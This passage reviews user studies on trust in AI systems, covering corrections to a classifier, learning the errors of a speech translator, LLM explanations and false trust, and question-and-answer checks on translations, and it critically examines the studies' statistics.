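The follow-up results were weaker. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) kept the system's accuracy at 80% and tested the effect of making corrections separately from the effect of believing that the system was learning. Among 107 people, making corrections had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy, although the paper's abstract reports that it lowered both. People who made corrections did think the system had got worse over time. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so this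 isn't an independent replication.

In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected the system's list of the most important words, although importance is partly a matter of opinion. Correcting the list had no effect on trust or estimated accuracy, and people thought the system was improving when it wasn't.

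Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that corrections harm trust when the task has an objectively correct answer, because people feel they are fixing a faulty machine. When the feedback is more subjective, people may feel they are teaching the system to think as they do. This explanation is plausible, but whether a passage came from a history book is just as objective as whether a picture contains a face. The tasks also differed in other ways. For example, only the people reading textbook passages saw which words had led to each result. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly.

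### Practice with a speech translator

People can also learn where a system fails by using it and bearing the consequences of their mistakes. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested this with 45 people and 16 French recordings machine-translated into English. For each recording, a computer program answered a question using only the English text. Before it did, participants could replace any sentence with a professional translation, which amounts to buying a reference answer.

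Each replacement reduced the reward for a correct answer. For a passage of four sentences, a correct answer earned 12 points with no replacements, 9 with one and 6 with two. If the program got the question wrong because a bad sentence remained, the participant lost 6 points. The best strategy was to find the sentence that mattered and replace only that one.

Participants improved with practice. The share of questions that the program got right rose by about 1.5 percentage points per question, and the reward by 0.13 points. But the reward rose only for people with intermediate or fluent French. People with basic French replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, becoming more cautious without getting much better at finding the errors. Some of the improvement in the other groups may have come from getting used to the game rather than from seeing the results, since everyone saw them.

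Unnatural or incomplete English was among the easiest signs of an error for participants to learn. The topic was the hardest. The system made more errors on sport than on science, but participants were slow to take this into account.

Han and colleagues also gave some participants a transcript of what the system had heard, and others a version with likely errors highlighted.

| Help | Average final score | Questions answered correctly |
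|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

A transcript can show that a translation is wrong because the system misheard a word. Transcripts seemed to help people with intermediate French most, raising their average score from 30 to 57, while fluent speakers' average fell from 71 to 54. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers relied on the transcript instead of listening carefully. But each average comes from only five or six people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced the whole pattern.

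Highlighting led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced every highlighted sentence. That was a mistake at the prices in this game, but it could be the right choice for a medical leaflet, where missing an error is much worse than paying a translator.

### Checking an answer without a reference

When there is no correct answer to show, designers can give people something else to check the output against. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several options in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with 25 people per group. The participants had finished high school, and they judged AI answers to problems that most of them couldn't solve, taken from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

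The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They also report how often people accepted right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
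| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against an answer widened the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong answers, but the model's full reasoning text, generated before it answered, widened it just as much. The figures therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning text got people to accept more right answers, while the arguments raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by about 7 points each. This makes the arguments the better choice when errors would do serious harm.

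The differences could also be due to chance. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the gap for two-sided arguments exceeds the gap for the bare answer by only about one and a half standard errors. Two-sided arguments may even unsettle people who know the subject. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, 80% of judgements were correct with the bare answer and 62% with arguments on both sides, though few participants said this.

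False trust also depends on the system's accuracy. If the acceptance rates for two-sided arguments stayed the same but the system were right 90% of the time, false trust would fall from 41% to about 7%. False trust may therefore be lower in one study than in another only because the AI was more accurate.

Readers of a translation often can't understand one of the two languages, and question-and-answer checks are a promising substitute for showing them the correct answer. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) asked English speakers whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 information were safe to share with a neighbour. An AI wrote questions about the English original and answered them twice, once from the original and once from the Spanish translated back into English. If the original said most cases in children were mild or moderate and the translation said they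 were mild to critical, the answers would differ and the reader could see where the two texts disagreed.

Each participant judged 20 translations, first without help and then with one of four kinds of help. The analysis included 18 people per group.

| Help | Correct decisions with help | Changed a correct decision to a wrong one | Kept a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
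| Translation back into English | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| AI's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |

The question-and-answer table did significantly better than the written assessment and the highlights, but not significantly better than translating the text back. Readers found the written assessment just as helpful as the table, even though the assessment led them to change more correct decisions to wrong ones.

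A warning is much more useful if the reader can understand what it points to. Highlights had little chance of helping here because they marked Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the highlights marked English text, and people who saw them got more questions right.

With every kind of help except the written assessment, people were still significantly better at recognising good translations than at catching bad ones. The question-and-answer table also relies on the translation back into English, which can introduce an error or hide one in the Spanish. Ki and colleagues used translations with deliberately inserted errors, and natural mistakes may be harder to expose with a question.

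Source links are easier to provide, but when Li and Aral added them to AI search answers, trust and willingness to share rose by about the same amount whether or not the links were valid. People also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so the links prompted some of them to look further.
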